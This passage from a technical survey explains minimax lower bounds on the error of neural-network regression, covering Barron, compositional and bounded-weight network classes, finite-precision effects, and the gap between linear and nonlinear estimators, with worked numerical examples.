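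The coarsest useful grid has two cells per axis and therefore $2^d$ cells, about a billion for $d=30$. By the explicit Gaussian calculation for the class $C_f\le1$ with $\sigma=1$, the sample size at which this grid balances is

$$n\approx 64\,d\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt\pi}\right)^{d}.$$

Each extra dimension multiplies it by about nine, so the 2.3 trillion samples for $d=10$ become about $10^{22}$ for $d=20$.

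Leaving most cells empty does not improve the bound. With only $k$ bumps, the norm estimate allows a squared amplitude proportional to $1/k$, so the total squared norm of the bumps does not depend on $k$. Because each cell has a small volume, this total is at most about $4\times10^{-10}$ in ten dimensions and $6\times10^{-17}$ in twenty, with two cells per axis. The estimator that returns zero has at most this error on the whole hypercube, so no choice of bumps on this grid can give a larger bound.

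Each wave fills the whole cube, and we can add waves one at a time, starting with the lowest frequencies. A full cube of frequencies would again contain too many waves, since even $R=1$ gives $3^{d-1}$. But with $d=10$, $\sigma=1$ and a million samples, 82 waves with $|\omega|\le\sqrt2$ fit into the class $C_f\le1$ at the amplitude $A=0.0014$ that makes the bracket 1/2. The lower bound is then $82/(8\times10^6)\approx10^{-5}$, compared with $1.5\times10^{-7}$ from the two-point method and $4\times10^{-11}$ from the Gaussian grid.

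Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, use this freedom to prove bounds whose constants do not depend on d at all. Their targets are combinations of units $\sqrt2\sin(\pi(\theta\cdot x-t))$ on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. The absolute inner weights of each unit add up to at most $v_0$, and the absolute output weights add up to at most $v_1$. For uniform inputs and noise variance 1, the minimax risk is at least a universal constant times

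$$\left(\frac{v_0v_1^2\log(1+d/v_0)}{n}\right)^{1/2}\ \text{for } d>v_0,\qquad \left(\frac{d\,v_1^2\log(1+v_0/d)}{n}\right)^{1/2}\ \text{for } d<v_0,$$

provided that n is not too large. The second bound is a power of $d/n$, and the first is a power of $(\log d)/n$ when $v_0$ is fixed.

The waves in the proof have integer frequency vectors $\theta$ with $\|\theta\|_1\le v_0$. The set as written contains both $\theta$ and $-\theta$, whose sines are not orthogonal. Keeping only the nonzero vectors with nonnegative entries fixes this and leaves $M=\binom{d+v_0}{v_0}-1$ waves, essentially the number used in the proof.

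Each function is the sum of only L of these M waves, each multiplied by $v_1/L$, so its squared norm is $v_1^2/L$. A lemma on binary codes gives a set of at least $\binom ML^{1/2}$ such functions, any two of which differ in at least $L/5$ waves. If $L\le\sqrt M$, the logarithm of their number is at least $\tfrac L4\log M$. In Fano's method, the divergence from the zero function is $nv_1^2/(2L)$, which is of the same order as this logarithm when L is of order $v_1\sqrt{n/\log M}$. The risk is then of order $v_1^2/L=v_1\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$.

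In the Ma and Yang hypercube, about half of the waves are present, and the difficulty is estimating M digits. Here the difficulty is finding which L of the M waves are present, and identifying each one takes about $\log M$ units of information. Klusowski and Barron compare their rates to those for high-dimensional linear regression, where the analyst must find a few relevant variables among many.

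For example, with 1,000 samples, 10,000 input coordinates, $v_0=2$ and $v_1=1$, there are about 50 million waves. With $L=12$, Fano's method shows that the guess is wrong with probability at least 0.53 and that the risk is at least 0.002. A grid of bumps would have at least $2^{10{,}000}$ cells.

The condition $L\le\sqrt M$ limits the sample size to about $M\log M/v_1^2$, up to constants. With $v_0=1$ there are only $d$ waves, so $d$ must be nearly as large as $n$. With $v_0=2$, a dimension of order $\sqrt n$ is enough. Some limit is unavoidable, because for fixed $d$ and $v_0$ the risk eventually falls faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Klusowski and Barron quote an upper bound of order $(d\,v_0^2v_1^2/n)^{1/2+1/(2d+2)}$. But the limit can be very large: with $d=v_0=50$ there are about $10^{29}$ waves, and for $v_1=1$ the limit on $n$ is about $7\times10^{30}$.

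When d is much larger than n, the upper and lower bounds do not match. The upper bounds are of order $(v_0^2v_1^4\log(d+1)/n)^\gamma$. For Gaussian noise, $\gamma=1/4$ for a greedy algorithm that adds units one by one, and $\gamma=1/3$ for least squares over a finite grid of weights. The lower bound has exponent 1/2. In the example, with constants set to 1, the upper bound with $\gamma=1/3$ is 0.33 and the lower bound is 0.13.

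The same lower bounds hold for networks of step units with inner budget 1 and output budget $\sqrt2\pi v_0v_1$, because a sine wave on the relevant interval is a mixture of step functions with total weight proportional to $v_0$. A similar identity extends the bounds to clipped linear units, each of which is the difference of two ReLU units up to a constant.

An older lower bound by the same two authors has $1/(d^4n)$ where one would expect $1/n$. In ten dimensions, the factor $d^4$ makes the bound about 215 times smaller. The bound falls as $d$ increases, but the minimax risk cannot, because functions that ignore the extra coordinates remain in the class.

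### How much of the difficulty is noise

The risk is much smaller when the measurements are exact. In *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, the analyst may choose the n inputs and any reconstruction method. For targets of spectral Barron norm at most 1, the best worst-case squared $L^2$ error is of order $n^{-(1+2s/d)}$, up to a power of $\log n$ in the upper bound whose exponent stays bounded as d grows.

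The lower bound adapts the random-sign argument for bounded functions, with a positive or negative bump in each of at least 4n cells. The bound still holds if the analyst chooses the inputs at random. Waves give the same bound for inputs fixed in advance, but the proof is less direct. Among 2n waves, the combinations that vanish at all n inputs form a space of dimension at least n. That space contains a combination whose coefficients are at most 1 in absolute value and equal $\pm1$ for at least n of the waves. This combination and its negative produce identical data.

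The upper bound uses a method that fits the samples with a combination of few waves by minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A function on the cube need not be periodic, so it must first be multiplied by a smooth cutoff, which worsens the fit near the faces. The proof therefore divides the cube into boxes that shrink towards the faces, reconstructs the function on each box from samples in a larger box, and joins the pieces.

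Both rates have the form $M^{-(1+2s/d)}$, where M is the number of waves or bumps that the data can resolve. M is about n for exact samples, but only $n^{d/(2d+2s)}$ for samples with noise of fixed variance, which is also the number of waves in the deep networks above. The table gives the values for $s=1$ and a million samples, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Dimension | Pieces resolved with noise | Squared error with noise | Squared error without noise |
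|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.00003 | $10^{-18}$ |
| 10 | 530 | 0.0005 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 100 | 930 | 0.0009 | $8\times10^{-7}$ |

As d grows, the exponents tend to 1/2 with noise and to 1 without it. Noise starts to matter when its variance exceeds about $n^{-(1+2s/d)}$. For ten dimensions, a million samples and targets between −1 and 1, this threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.00025.

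## Deep-network classes: composed functions, fixed architectures and bounded weights

A single norm defines each shallow-network class above, but theorems about deeper networks use several kinds of function class. Some assume that the target is a composition of simple functions, which need not be networks. Others allow the target to be any network of a fixed size, or any network whose weights satisfy a norm bound. The lower bounds differ between these classes, and grids of bumps work better for some than for others.

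### Compositions of simple functions

The best-known class of compositions comes from *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber. The target has the form

$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0 ,$$

where $g_i$ turns $d_i$ variables into $d_{i+1}$ variables, with $d_0=d$ and $d_{q+1}=1$. Each component of $g_i$ depends on at most $t_i$ of its inputs and lies in a Hölder class with smoothness $\beta_i$ and a fixed radius. For example, $g_{11}(g_{01}(x_1,x_3),g_{02}(x_1,x_2))$ has three inputs and $t_0=t_1=2$. The number of layers in the composition need not equal the depth of the fitted network.

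The rate depends on the effective smoothness of each layer,

$$\beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1),\qquad \phi_n=\max_i\ n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

So $\phi_n$ is Stone's rate for the hardest layer, with $t_i$ in place of $d$ and $\beta_i^*$ in place of $\beta$. The product in $\beta_i^*$ accounts for the effect of later layers on a small error. A later function with smoothness 1/2, such as the square root, can turn an error of 0.01 into 0.1. A later function with smoothness above 1 may be the identity, which does not shrink errors, so the product uses $\min(\beta_\ell,1)$.

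Suppose d = 100 and we combine the variables in pairs. The first layer has 50 functions of two variables, the second has 25 functions, each taking two outputs of the first, and the seventh layer outputs a single number. If every component is Lipschitz, then $t_i=2$ and $\beta_i^*=1$ throughout, and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. For arbitrary Lipschitz functions of 100 variables it is $n^{-1/51}$. With a million samples and constants set to 1, the error is 0.001 for the composed functions and 0.76 for the arbitrary ones.

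Rough layers can cancel this advantage. If all seven layers have smoothness 1/2, the first has effective smoothness 1/128 and the rate is $n^{-1/129}$, which is slower than the $n^{-1/101}$ rate for arbitrary functions of 100 variables with smoothness 1/2. The whole composition has smoothness of only 1/128, so it need not belong to that class.

### Carrying the bumps through the layers

Schmidt-Hieber proves that no estimator can beat $\phi_n$ by more than a constant factor. Let i be the hardest layer, write t and $\beta$ for its $t_i$ and $\beta_i$, and let b be the product of $\min(\beta_\ell,1)$ over later layers, so that $\beta^*=\beta b$. The proof chooses the layers like this:

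- The layers before i pass on their first t inputs unchanged.
- Layer i computes $h^\beta\sum_j\omega_j\varphi_j(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, a grid of $h^{-t}$ bumps in t variables, up to a constant factor.
- Each later layer $\ell$ raises the first variable to the power $\min(\beta_\ell,1)$ and ignores the rest.

If the bumps are nonnegative and have disjoint supports, raising their sum to the power b raises each bump to that power separately. The composition is therefore

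$$f_\omega(x)=h^{\beta^*}\sum_j\omega_j\,\varphi_j(x_1,\dots,x_t)^{\,b},$$

which is an ordinary hypercube in t variables with amplitude $h^{\beta^*}$. The bandwidth $h=n^{-1/(2\beta^*+t)}$ gives the rate. The paper uses the Varshamov-Gilbert lemma and a version of Fano's method, but Assouad's lemma also works.

In the example with 100 variables, we can use the two-dimensional pyramid, which has $\kappa=1/24$. With $\sigma=1$ and Lipschitz constant 1, the balance condition is $nh^4=24$, so 240,000 samples give $h=0.1$. The grid divides the $(x_1,x_2)$ square into 100 cells and leaves the other 98 coordinates undivided, so each cell contains about 2,400 samples. The lower bound is $0.1^2/(24\times8)\approx0.00005$.

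Every function in this hypercube depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the bound holds even if the analyst knows that. It therefore reflects the difficulty of learning one component but not of discovering the structure. The upper bound still has the same exponent. Schmidt-Hieber shows that least squares over networks with about $n\phi_n\log n$ nonzero weights has risk of order at most $\phi_n\log^3n$. In the example, this means about 14,000 nonzero weights for a million samples, but with all constants set to 1, the guarantee falls below 1 only at about 25 million samples.

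The lower bound requires $t_i\le\min(d_0,\dots,d_{i-1})$ for every layer, so that the earlier layers can pass t separate variables to the layer with the bumps. Suppose instead that the first layer turns a single input x into ten variables, and the second is a Lipschitz function of all ten. The formula gives a rate of $n^{-1/6}$. But as x varies, the ten variables trace out only a curve, and most bumps in ten dimensions lie off it. If the first layer is also Lipschitz, the composition is a Lipschitz function of one variable, so its true rate is $n^{-2/3}$. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the minimax rate is hard to determine when the condition fails.

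Additive models, $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, satisfy the condition. The first layer computes the $f_j$, and the second adds them up. Addition depends on all d variables but is infinitely smooth, so the first layer determines the rate, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For $f(x)=g\big(\sum_jf_j(x_j)\big)$, with an unknown outer function $g$ of smoothness $\gamma$, the rate is the slower of $n^{-2\beta^*/(2\beta^*+1)}$ and $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$, where $\beta^*=\beta\min(\gamma,1)$. If $\beta=\gamma=1/2$, these are $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, so the inner functions are harder to learn than the outer one.

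The same paper also proves a lower bound for wavelet series estimators. These expand the target in products of localised oscillations, one factor per coordinate, and estimate a chosen set of coefficients. Consider targets $g(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, where $g$ has smoothness $\alpha\le1$. A zigzag $g$ at a fine scale $2^{-j}$ gives a constant multiple of $2^{jd}$ coefficients of size about $2^{-j(2\alpha+d)/2}$. Estimating a coefficient adds at least $1/n$ to the squared error, and omitting it adds the square of the coefficient. When $j$ is chosen to make these two errors equal, the total is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. One bad target is enough for this bound because it covers only wavelet estimators. In 100 dimensions with $\alpha=1$, their rate is no better than $n^{-1/51}$, whereas the network rate is $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms.

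### Compositions with missing inputs

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Deep learning with missing data*, extend the compositional class to data with missing input values. They fill in these values using any imputation rule that does not depend on the training data, and record which inputs were observed. The target is the mean response given the filled-in inputs and this observation pattern.

The pattern of missing values matters even in simple cases. In one of their examples, the response is $3X_1^2$ plus noise, with $X_1$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, and zeros replace missing values. If $X_1$ is observed and close to zero, the mean response is close to 0, but if it is missing, the mean is 1. A network that receives only the filled-in value can't distinguish the two cases.

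With d inputs there are up to $2^d$ patterns, but many of them may share the same regression function, as in this example, where only two functions occur. Suppose that the patterns fall into $G$ groups, and that group k has probability $\pi_k$ and its own compositional function with hardest-layer parameters $\beta_k^*$ and $t_k$. Then the minimax risk is at least a constant times

$$\sum_{k=1}^G\pi_k\,(n\pi_k)^{-2\beta_k^*/(2\beta_k^*+t_k)} .$$

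This is what we would get by solving G unrelated regression problems. About $n\pi_k$ samples belong to group k, the other samples need not carry any information about its function, and a new input belongs to the group with probability $\pi_k$. The theorem has the same kind of dimension condition as before, and it also requires the patterns in group k to share at least $t_k$ observed inputs, not counting one fixed coordinate.

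When the components are Lipschitz functions of two variables, group k contributes $\sqrt{\pi_k/n}$ to the total error, where $\pi_k$ is the group's probability and $n$ is the sample size. With a million samples, the total is 0.001 for a single group and about 0.003 for ten equally likely groups. A group with probability 1% contributes only 0.0001, although the error within that group is 0.01.

The matching estimator uses one network for the filled-in inputs, a second to compress the pattern into a few numbers, and a third to combine their outputs. Up to powers of log n, its risk is of the order of the lower bound plus a term $s\log s/n$ for learning the groups, where s is the number of weights needed to tell the groups apart. This term is negligible when a few inputs determine the group.

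### All networks of a fixed size

Now let the target be any ReLU network with a given architecture and no limit on its weights. One hidden layer of 2M units is enough for a row of M tents along the first coordinate, with a kink at the start and at the centre of each cell. Changing only the output weights switches on any subset of the tents. Each tent has squared norm $A^2\kappa/M$. The balance condition is $A^2\kappa=M\sigma^2/n$, and Assouad's lemma gives

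$$R_n\ \ge\ \frac{M\sigma^2}{8n} .$$

When the architecture is fixed, M does not grow with n, so the bound is of order $1/n$. This is the parametric rate, as in linear regression with M coefficients, where the risk is about $M\sigma^2/n$.

An upper bound by Ma and colleagues shows that this is the right power of n. If the target is a network with s nonzero weights and L hidden layers, least squares over such networks, with clipped predictions, has risk at most of order $sL/n$, up to logarithms. The theorem allows weights of any size but assumes that the responses have Gaussian-like tails. Schmidt-Hieber has a similar bound for networks with bounded weights and outputs.

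The bound $M\sigma^2/(8n)$ grows with $M$, and the height of the bumps grows as $\sqrt{M\sigma^2/(n\kappa)}$. The next table uses 10,000 samples, $\sigma=1$ and tents of height at most 1.

| Number of tents | Peak height | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| 3,333 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.076 |

When M is of the same order as n, the tents reach the maximum height, and the bound no longer depends on n. With more tents, most cells contain no sample, and the bound approaches $\kappa/4\approx0.083$. This resembles the coin-flip argument for bounded functions, except that the coin flips in that argument determined signs.

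The table also explains which classes can have intermediate rates. If a class allows only up to a fixed number of bumps, they can never prove more than the parametric rate. If it allows any number of bumps at some fixed height A, we can let M tend to infinity for each n, and the risk is at least $A^2\kappa/4$ for every n. To get a rate slower than $1/n$ that still tends to zero, we need a class that allows any number of bumps but forces them to become lower as they multiply. Say the largest allowed height is of order $M^{-\gamma}$. The balance condition then gives M of order $n^{1/(2\gamma+1)}$, and the lower bound is of order

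$$\frac Mn=n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)} .$$

A Hölder class has $\gamma=\beta/d$, the compositional class has $\gamma=\beta^*/t$, and the spectral Barron class has $\gamma=\tfrac12+s/d$. These values reproduce all three rates.

Limiting the size of the weights makes narrow bumps small, as it did for shallow networks. It is also more realistic for modern networks than limiting the number of weights. Schmidt-Hieber's example is AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images. The class of all networks with that many weights is likely too rich for any useful worst-case guarantee.

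### A lower bound for networks with bounded weights

Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, study ReLU networks with L hidden layers and no biases. The absolute weights into each unit of the first hidden layer add up to at most 1, and all the absolute weights in later layers together add up to at most v. The inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, the noise is Gaussian, and the loss is the squared $L^2$ distance under the input distribution. For large d, their bound is

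$$R_n\ \ge\ c\,\sigma V\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}},\qquad V=\Big(\frac vL\Big)^L,$$

where c is a numerical constant. It limits learning, since it holds for every estimator.

The proof has no bumps. Its building blocks are the d units $\max(x_k,0)$, one per coordinate. We choose $\lambda$ of them and set

$$f_w(x)=\frac V\lambda\sum_{k=1}^dw_k\max(x_k,0),$$

where w is a string of zeros and ones with exactly $\lambda$ ones. A deep network can compute this function because a ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so layers with nonnegative weights act like a matrix product. The paper illustrates this with matrices that spread each layer's weights over all $\lambda$ units. This would shrink the functions as $\lambda$ grows, although the proof treats the factor as a constant. The fix is to add up the $\lambda$ units right after the first hidden layer and to give each later layer a single weight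 $v/L$.

Two such functions whose strings differ in $\rho$ places have squared distance

$$\Big(\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\Big)\Big(\frac V\lambda\Big)^2\rho\ \approx\ 0.34\,\Big(\frac V\lambda\Big)^2\rho .$$

Fano's method then works as it did for Klusowski and Barron's sparse sums of waves. Choosing $\lambda$ of order $(V/\sigma)\sqrt{n/\log d}$ gives a risk of order $V^2/\lambda$, as the theorem states.

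For example, let $d=10{,}000$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=V=1$. With $\lambda=7$ there are about $2\times10^{24}$ strings, and any two differ in at least two places. Identifying the string takes 56 nats of information, but the data provide at most 24. Any guess of the string is therefore wrong with probability at least 0.55, and the risk is at least 0.0019. Since $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ is 0.096, the constant in the bound is small, about 0.02.

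Depth enters only through V. For $v=10$, V is 10 with one hidden layer, 39 with four, 1 with ten and about $10^{-6}$ with twenty. A deeper network divides the same budget among more layers, and the class shrinks quickly once each layer's share is below 1.

The required d depends on n. In the proof, the logarithm of the number of strings is at least $\tfrac\lambda4\log d$ only when $\lambda$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. For $V=\sigma=1$, the theorem as stated therefore covers sample sizes up to about $d\log d$. For n between about $d\log d$ and $d^2$, the construction still gives $1/\sqrt n$, with a smaller logarithm. For larger n, all d units can be present at a barely detectable height, and the bound becomes the parametric $d\sigma^2/n$. Golestaneh and colleagues describe $1/\sqrt n$ as the "correct rate" for deep learning without additional assumptions. For a network of fixed size, though,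 the upper bound of Ma, Wang and Samworth implies that the rate is eventually $1/n$ up to logarithms. The $1/\sqrt n$ rate therefore applies when n is not too large compared with the input dimension, or when the width is unlimited.

Golestaneh and colleagues also trained networks on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 with training sets of increasing size. A curve $a+b/\sqrt n$ fitted the test error better than $a+b/n$. This fits the theory only loosely, because they compared just these two exponents, they used cross-entropy loss for the images, and a minimax bound does not determine the error on any particular dataset.

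### Why a full grid of bumps cannot do better

Maiale and colleagues consider networks with a different norm. For each layer, take the largest sum of absolute weights and bias into one unit, count a hidden layer as at least 1, and multiply over the layers. The product must be at most K, and the width is unlimited. The main tool is a bound on how well such networks can match random signs. Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be points in the cube and $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_M$ independent fair signs. Then

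$$\mathbb E\,\sup_g\ \frac1M\Big|\sum_{i=1}^M\epsilon_i\,g(x_i)\Big|\ \le\ K\sqrt{\frac{2(L+1+\log d)}{M}},$$

up to a minor change in the constant for networks with biases. The supremum runs over all networks g in the class.

This inequality also limits the height of bumps. Suppose the class contains every on/off combination of M disjoint bumps of height A, and let the points be their centres. For any draw of signs, the class contains the function that has bumps exactly where the sign is +1, and for this function the average is A/2 in expectation. Hence A is at most of order $K\sqrt{(L+\log d)/M}$. In the notation above, $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, so no full grid of bumps can prove a rate slower than $n^{-1/2}$ for this class. In high dimension this limit is much stricter than the one from the networks' Lipschitz constant K, which alone would allow a height of order $M^{-1/d}$.

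Maiale and colleagues use the inequality to limit approximation. Their theorem concerns functions with Hölder smoothness r and radius 1, where $d>2r$. For some function in this class, every network with norm product K and depth L, however wide, has a maximum error over the cube of at least a constant times

$$(K^2L)^{-r/(d-2r)} .$$

The proof resembles that of Li and colleagues, but uses the inequality instead of their digit count. It places a positive or negative bump of height about $N^{-r}$ at each of $N^d$ grid points. A network class that approximated every sign pattern to within a small fraction of this height would contain at least $2^{N^d/4}$ well-separated functions. By the inequality, the logarithm of that number is at most of order $K^2L\,N^{2r}$. Since $N^d$ grows faster than $N^{2r}$, a fine enough grid gives a contradiction.

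For d = 10, r = 1, ten layers, K = 100 and constants set to 1, the bound is 0.24. An error of 0.01 would require $K^2L=10^{16}$, or K of about 30 million with ten layers.

For activations other than ReLU, the published proof treats a factor of order log N as a constant. An easy fix is to add the d linear functions $Kx_j$ to the class. This raises the class's ability to match random signs by at most a constant factor and ensures that this ability is large enough to remove the logarithm. The theorem then holds as stated.

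### Bumps from finite precision

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, prove a lower bound on the error of learning from noiseless data. An algorithm chooses $m$ inputs, one after another and possibly at random, and receives the target's value at each. The target may be any tanh network with depth $L$, width $B$ and weights of limited size. The computer rounds every value below a threshold $\varepsilon_p$ to zero. The worst-case error in the $L^p$ norm is then at least a constant times $m^{-1/p}$, for all $m$ up to a limit that grows exponentially with the depth.

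The threshold is necessary because tanh networks are analytic and so include no compactly supported bumps. The construction makes the tails of a bump too small to register:

1. The first layer computes differences of shifted tanh functions, which gives a ridge around the chosen centre in each coordinate.
2. The second layer averages the ridges and subtracts a constant. The result is positive near the centre and negative outside a small cube.
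3. The middle layers apply $z\mapsto\tanh(az)$ repeatedly, with $a>1$. This pushes positive values towards a number $z^*$ with $\tanh(az^*)=z^*$ and negative values towards $-z^*$.
4. The last layer adds $z^*$, so that the output is almost zero outside the cube.

The proof places such a bump at each point of a grid with more than 2m cells. At least half of the bumps then contain none of the algorithm's chosen inputs, and for each of these the algorithm receives the same rounded values as for the zero function. A network of this size can put one bump anywhere, but it can't produce every on/off combination of bumps. The undetected function is therefore a single bump of fixed height on a volume of order 1/m, so its $L^p$ norm is of order $m^{-1/p}$.

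Berner, Grohs and Voigtländer (2023) earlier obtained the smaller power $m^{-1/p-1/s}$ for ReLU networks, where $s\le d$ is the number of coordinates in which the bumps vary. The height of a ReLU bump shrinks in proportion to its width because the weights limit its slope, whereas a tanh bump keeps its height as it narrows, until further narrowing would need more depth than the network has.

In Grohs and Trödler's main example, the inputs have 15 dimensions, the networks have 12 layers of width 45 with weights of at most 2, and the threshold is $10^{-69}$. With up to $10^{71}$ samples, the maximum error is still at least 0.49. Double-precision arithmetic can represent numbers far below $10^{-69}$, so it would not round these tails to zero. Grohs and Trödler report that the example still works for a threshold of $10^{-306}$ and $10^{13}$ samples. They add that if a constant were added to the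 network's output, much larger tails would be lost to rounding, because the relative accuracy of double precision is only about $10^{-16}$. The regression model does not need a threshold, because the noise hides tails of $10^{-69}$.

The result is much weaker for squared error. With p = 2 and bumps that vary in two coordinates, the lower bound on the squared $L^2$ error for the same networks is about 0.0013/m, or about $10^{-9}$ for a million samples. With noise of variance 1, a single bump at a known location gives a lower bound of 0.125/m, which is about a hundred times larger.

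## What the rates say about when networks generalise well

Deep ReLU networks attain the minimax rate over Hölder classes, compositional classes and, as Ma and Yang show, spectral Barron classes. Shallow networks with weight decay attain it over the ReLU variation class. These results explain why networks generalise well only if the true function lies in the class, the trained network resembles the one in the theorem, the worst case resembles ordinary problems, and n is large enough for the rate to show. It also matters whether other methods do worse, since a local polynomial estimator attains Stone's rate too.

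### The gap between networks and linear methods

A linear method predicts with a weighted sum of the responses, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Kernel ridge regression, smoothing splines and local averages are all linear if the analyst fixes their tuning parameters in advance. So, approximately, is a very wide network whose weights barely move in training, because it behaves like a kernel method. Parhi and Nowak prove that, for large n, every linear method has a worst-case risk over the ReLU variation class of at least a constant times

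$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{3/(d+3)} .$$

The hard targets in the proof are single ridges, functions that vary in only one direction. A ridge with a tent profile of width h and height A has ReLU norm 8A/h, so a norm of 1 allows a height of h/8 and a squared $L^2$ norm of order $h^3$. The unit ball has room for about $h^{-(d-1)}$ clearly different directions and 1/h positions along each, which makes about $K=h^{-d}$ ridges. Parhi and Nowak use ridgelet analysis, a theory due to Emmanuel Candès, to get exactly orthogonal functions of this size and number. (Their formula for the size lacks a minus sign in the exponent, but the rate they state is the correct one.)

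Now suppose that the target is one of K orthogonal functions with squared norm $\delta^2$. The data amount to one noisy coefficient per function, with noise variance $\sigma^2/n$. A linear method must fix in advance the factor c by which it multiplies the coefficients, and its error is

$$(1-c)^2\delta^2+Kc^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

When $K\sigma^2/n=\delta^2$, the best factor is $c = 1/2$ and the error is $\delta^2/2$. Using a different factor for each coefficient, or mixing the coefficients, does not reduce the average error over the $K$ targets. Setting $\delta^2=h^3$ and $K=h^{-d}$ gives $h^{d+3}=\sigma^2/n$, and the bound follows.

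For d = 10, σ = 1 and a million samples, with constants set to 1, there are about 41,000 ridges. The target's one nonzero coefficient is 0.2, and the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.001. A linear method can reduce the total noise across the 41,000 coefficients only by shrinking the signal too, so its error is at least 0.02. A nonlinear method that drops every coefficient below 0.005 has an error of about 0.000002 on the same targets. The minimax risk is larger than this nonlinear error, of order 0.0004, because the class also contains sums of many ridges.

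The table compares exponents of n. The last two columns give the factor by which n must grow to halve the error.

| Class and method | Exponent | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 | Factor, d = 10 | Factor, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU variation, best method | $\frac{d+3}{2d+3}$ | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ReLU variation, linear methods (at most) | $\frac{3}{d+3}$ | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 20 | 22 billion |
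| Lipschitz, best method | $\frac{2}{d+2}$ | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 64 | $2\times10^{15}$ |

In high dimension, linear methods do little better on the variation class than the best method does on the class of all Lipschitz functions. In one dimension, the gap between linear methods and the best method on the variation class would be hard to see in an experiment. The ratio of their errors grows by a factor of 1.4 between a thousand and a million samples, compared with 10 in ten dimensions.

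Parhi and Nowak illustrate the gap with pictures. In one dimension, the target oscillates quickly in some places and slowly in others. A cubic smoothing spline, a linear method, either flattens the fast part or follows the noise in the slow part, depending on its penalty. The fit that corresponds to a shallow ReLU network with weight decay handles both parts. In two dimensions, they compare the network with a thin-plate spline. Both methods recover a sum of three Gaussians well, but only the network recovers a triangular wave in a random direction. Parhi and Nowak set the penalties by hand and report no error values, so the comparisons are only qualitative. The pictures do agree with the theory, in which smooth bumps give networks no advantage in the rate.

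The gap separates linear from nonlinear methods, and networks are not the only nonlinear ones. In one dimension, wavelet shrinkage also attains $n^{-4/5}$.

### If the target is outside the class

No one can compute the variation norm of the function that maps a photograph to its label, and the norm may well be infinite, as it is for some Lipschitz functions of ten variables. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the guarantee for weight decay weakens gradually.

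Consider least squares over the functions with norm at most C. Up to constants, its risk is at most the squared distance from the target to this class plus the risk bound for targets inside it, which is $C^{2d/(2d+3)}n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ for σ = 1, ignoring logarithms. Take any Lipschitz target and smooth it at scale h. This changes it by an amount of order h. The smoothed function has a Sobolev norm of order $(d+3)/2$, and hence a variation norm, of at most about $h^{-(d+1)/2}$, because each derivative beyond the first costs a factor of 1/h. With C equal to this value, the risk is at most of order

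$$h^2+h^{-d(d+1)/(2d+3)}\,n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)} .$$

The two terms are equal at $h=n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the risk is then of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, which is Stone's rate for Lipschitz functions. So a shallow network with well-tuned weight decay loses its fast rate when the target is only Lipschitz, but it still matches Stone's rate. The tuning matters because the right $C$ grows with $n$, like $n^{11/24}$ for $d=10$.

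It is harder to tell from a network's success which class the target belongs to. Suppose the error in a problem with 100 inputs falls like $n^{-1/2}$. This is close to the rate for the ReLU variation class, $n^{-0.51}$, but it is also the rate for compositions of Lipschitz functions of two variables, and for arbitrary Lipschitz functions if the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface.

### Data of low intrinsic dimension

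Inputs often have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. If they lie on a surface of dimension $d^*$, only about $h^{-d^*}$ cells of a grid contain any data, and each of these contains about $nh^{d^*}$ samples. The bandwidth calculation then works with $d^*$ in place of $d$, for both the lower and upper bounds. *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution* (Liu, Cheng and Liao, 2024) reviews several theorems of this kind. Least squares over suitable ReLU networks attains the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$ up to logarithms whenever about $r^{-d^*}$ cubes of side $r$ cover the inputs. For Lipschitz functions of 1,000 coordinates and a million samples, the rate with constants set to 1 is 0.97, but it falls to 0.02 if the inputs lie on a five-dimensional surface.

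This helps to explain why learning from images or text is possible, but it is not an advantage of networks over other methods. The $k$ nearest neighbours of a point lie within a distance of about $(k/n)^{1/d^*}$, whatever the number of coordinates, so a simple average over neighbours adapts to the intrinsic dimension without needing it as an input. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* credits this observation to Kpotufe (2011), and points out that in the usual network theorems the network class is chosen using $d^*$.

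Real data lie near such surfaces rather than exactly on them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, therefore ignore a region of small probability and count the cubes that cover the rest. They motivate this with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs of 50,176 pixels each. For Lipschitz functions of that many variables, the rate at this sample size is 0.9994 with constants set to 1, and halving it would take $2^{25{,}089}$ times as much data. Yet by 2017 a network's top five guesses missed the correct label only 2.25% of the time.

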